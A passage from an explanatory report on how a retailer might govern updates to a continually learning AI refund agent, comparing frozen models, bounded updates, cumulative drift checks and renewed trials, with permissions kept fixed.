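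Some faults get past every test on old claims, so the retailer should also delay the release of each new version. For a week, the version can decide live claims without its decisions taking effect, then handle a small share of them for real. If customers usually take three weeks to complain, a version that has been live for one week will seem better than its predecessor even if it is no better. The retailer should compare its complaints with those the old version had received after the same time live, and keep the old version ready in case the rollback rules require a return to it.

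### The approved agent or the current one

An agent that keeps learning after its trial is no longer the same agent that passed, but if it stops learning, it won't keep up with changes in its work. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which models that had stopped learning lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years, even when they could look things up. A refund desk's work may change more slowly than the news, but it still involves new products, frauds and rules.

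A frozen agent is simple to inspect, and freezing suits tasks that rarely change and in which mistakes do serious harm. It works only if the firm freezes everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including its instructions, tools and memory. A firm that rents its model also needs the supplier to keep the old version available. The drawback is that every new situation goes to a person or gets an outdated answer.

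*Bounded updates* let the agent change within limits that someone has approved in advance. For example, the add-on for plugging in cables can adjust the large model's movements but is trained to stay close to them. For agents that work with language, limiting the size of the change to the software works poorly, because one sentence in a memory file can change thousands of decisions. The retailer should instead limit how much the agent's behaviour changes. It might let an update go live automatically if the update changes no more than 2% of the answers in the fixed test and none involving more than $200.

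Twelve monthly updates that each alter 2% of the answers could together alter 24%, even though every update passed. The retailer should therefore compare each update with the version it last approved, not just with last month's. Amin and colleagues guard against a similar problem by starting every round of training from the same original model and using all the data collected so far, which helped them avoid drift between rounds.

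Renewed approval requires the changed agent to repeat the trial. This gives the best evidence but is slow. At the refund desk, 3,000 checked claims take about five weeks and cost $2,500 in clerks' time. Four updates a year would cost $10,000 and keep the agent on trial for 20 weeks, and monthly updates would keep it in the Supervised phase permanently.

Tablan and colleagues present written memory partly as a way to avoid the fresh evaluation that every change to a model's weights requires. But in their own experiment, memory more than doubled one model's success rate, and an agent that has changed that much needs a new trial even though its weights are the same. People can read the memory, though, and deleting a bad entry is easier than removing a bad habit from a trained model.

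The retailer can set different update policies for different parts of the agent's work. It can allow bounded updates to how the agent acknowledges claims and replaces cheap items, where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. The way the agent handles refusals and large refunds can stay fixed except for two planned updates a year, each with a new trial. Permissions, such as access to bank accounts, should never change through learning. If the law changes between planned updates, a clerk can write the new rule by hand, which is slower than letting the agent adapt but makes clear who decided what the agent should do.
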